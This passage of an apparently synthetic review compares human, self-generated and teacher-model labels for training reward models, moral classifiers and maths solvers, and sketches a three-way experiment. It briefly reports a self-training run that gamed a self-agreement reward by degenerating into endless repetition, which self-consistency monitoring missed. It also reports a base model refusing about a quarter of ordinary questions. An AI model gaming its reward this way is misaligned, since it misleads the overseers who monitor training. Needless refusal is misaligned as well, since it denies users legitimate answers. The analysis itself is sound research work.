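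Human labels might have done better if several people had labelled each training pair, as in the TikTok study. GPT-4o was also a fairly weak teacher. It is a 2024 model and labelled the pairs without any examples, although the researchers took the majority of ten answers. They suspect that the human preferences used to train GPT-4o limit how well it can judge helpfulness and harmlessness. That would explain why its labels and the human labels produced nearly the same accuracy.

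The 9-point lead over GPT-4o on TruthfulQA is harder to trust, although it looks more impressive. ICM's consistency rule for that dataset relied on the correct answers, and GPT-4o had no help from them.

Judging the blog posts is an extreme case of a task that people do badly. Five hired annotators were right on only 60 percent of the test pairs, while the model trained on its own labels reached 79.7 percent. A model trained on its own labels could also outperform annotators on safety questions that need specialist knowledge, if the model has that knowledge and the annotators don't.

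### Reward models for Claude

Wen and colleagues also trained reward models for two Claude models. For the human-labelled versions, they used Anthropic's production-grade labels, which are probably much better than Alpaca's. They tested the reward models on RewardBench, a set of paired replies that covers chat, safety and reasoning.

With 5,000 labels from each source, self-generated labels were slightly better for Claude 3.5 Haiku, the weaker model. For Claude 4 Sonnet, human labels were better on average. They helped most on two difficult parts of the test, where most of the reward models were close to chance but the Sonnet model trained on human labels reached 66 percent.

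The result reversed when human labels were scarce. Training on 5,000 self-generated labels beat training on 512 human labels by 6 percent for Sonnet and 15.2 percent for Haiku. A developer who can get only a few hundred good human labels may therefore do better with thousands of labels from the model itself. When thousands of good human labels are available, a strong model seems to learn things from them that it can't learn from its own labels.

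The paper's abstract emphasises a more favourable result, that the assistants trained with the two Sonnet reward models scored equally well on average. Another Anthropic model, a reward model for Claude 4 Opus, scored their replies, and people might not have rated the assistants equally.

### Moral judgements

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) applied ICM to everyday morality, using two Llama models, a Mistral model and an OLMo model. One dataset, Norm Bank, contains claims such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice", which the model marks true or false. The other, ETHICS, covers commonsense morality, duties, justice and utilitarian comparisons.

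On a sample of 2,024 Norm Bank claims, ICM's labels were at least 81 percent accurate for every model. For three of the four models, fine-tuning on these labels gave slightly better results than fine-tuning on human labels. On most ETHICS tasks, fine-tuning on self-generated labels matched fine-tuning on human labels.

According to the paper, the models trained on human labels started as chat models, while those trained on self-generated labels started as pretrained models. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of the label source with the effect of earlier chat training. The two datasets also overlap, because Norm Bank includes the commonsense items from ETHICS.

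ICM did best on commonsense morality, where it raised Mistral's accuracy from 67 to 96 percent. It was weakest on the utilitarian task, where accuracy rose only from 52 to 60 percent for the smaller Llama model, from 49 to 60 percent for Mistral and from 76 to 82 percent for the larger Llama model. This task asks which of two experiences is more pleasant. One item compares a game of hide-and-seek in which a younger brother giggles throughout with one that tires him enough to take a nap without whining. Safety policies also require people to weigh outcomes like this when a request could help some readers and harm others.

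Alizadeh and colleagues then tested for social bias, using 8,094 statements that a particular group has, or should have, a particular human right. The pretrained models made errors on 12.0 percent of the statements, the chat models on 9.9 percent and ICM on 4.1 percent. The test didn't include a version trained on human labels, so it doesn't show that self-generated labels are less biased than human ones.

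The test measures how consistently a model affirms these rights, so a model that marked every statement true would make no errors. This weakness matters particularly for ICM, which is known to drift towards giving every example the same label when its consistency rule doesn't prevent it. Adding false statements about rights would show whether the lower error rate reflects less bias or only more "true" answers.

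### Teacher labels and teacher explanations

*DART* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much harm a teacher's labelling mistakes do, using a different task. Its classifier decides whether a question calls for recognising real differences between groups. For example, a Catholic diocese may prefer a Catholic as its director of religious education, but an employer shouldn't consider ethnicity when hiring a software engineer.

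A teacher model wrote a short explanation for each training label, and Llama-3-8B learned to produce both the explanation and the label. Accuracy was 0.682 when the teacher explained the correct labels and 0.641 when it explained its own predicted labels. Llama scored 0.390 before training, partly because it refused to answer or gave an unusable answer for 26.8 percent of the questions. Training on the teacher's labels therefore produced about 86 percent of the improvement that training on the correct labels did.

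Explanations made a bigger difference than correct labels. When Pan and colleagues trained on correct labels without explanations, accuracy was only 0.524. The written intents in AIMS support the same conclusion. Spending part of a labelling budget on explanations may improve results more than spending it all on labels.

Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Gains*, found a much larger advantage for a teacher model on mathematics problems. They trained Qwen3-8B for three rounds on solutions written either by Qwen itself or by a larger model, gpt-oss-120b. Both versions used problems from the same collection and similar amounts of training data. They tested the models on 60 problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. Where the table lists several numbers, each is from a separate training run.

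| Training solutions | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Rarely solved problems improved, out of 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen's own, if they matched its majority answer | +3.3, −1.5, +0.7 | 2, 1, 0 |
| Qwen's own, if the answer was correct | +1.8 | 2 |
| The teacher's, if the answer was correct | +13.0, +14.7, +15.8 | 10, 11, 8 |

The last column covers problems that the untrained model had solved at most five times in 1,408 attempts. The teacher clearly made these rare successes more common. But the untrained model had never solved ten of the problems, and on those ten the teacher's advantage was not statistically significant, so it is uncertain whether the teacher taught Qwen to solve problems it previously could not solve at all.

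The second row shows that Qwen needed new solutions. Even when the researchers used the answer key to select Qwen's own correct solutions, accuracy rose by only 1.8 points. A teacher's "harmful" label contains far less information than a worked solution, so the teacher's advantage will probably be smaller for safety classifiers. It could be larger if the teacher also explains, for example, why an unfamiliar combination of chemicals is dangerous.

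One of the self-training runs also shows that a developer who monitors training only by a model's agreement with itself can miss a failure. Xu and colleagues rewarded Qwen for matching its own majority answer. Over one round, the majority answers became more unanimous and their accuracy rose from 77.9 to 85.1 percent, but the share of test answers that ran past the length limit rose from 47 to 96 percent because the model had begun to repeat itself endlessly.

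### What a three-way test would need

The missing experiment wouldn't be expensive. At the price Hakimi and colleagues paid, three human labels on each of 5,000 prompts would cost about $1,250, though long or disguised prompts would cost more because they take longer to label. The annotators, the teacher and the model in training should all receive the same written policy, including a few rules an outsider wouldn't guess. Researchers would then train the same starting model several times on each set of labels. They should test single human labels separately from majority votes, because the TikTok and Alpaca comparisons used only single labels for training.

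Different people should label the test set, without seeing any model's output. The test set would also have to be fairly large. If one classifier is right and another wrong on 8 percent of prompts, an 80 percent chance of detecting a two-point difference in their accuracy would take about 1,600 test prompts, slightly fewer than WildGuardTest has. Detecting a 1.1-point difference, the size of the F1 gain in AIMS, would take about 5,200.
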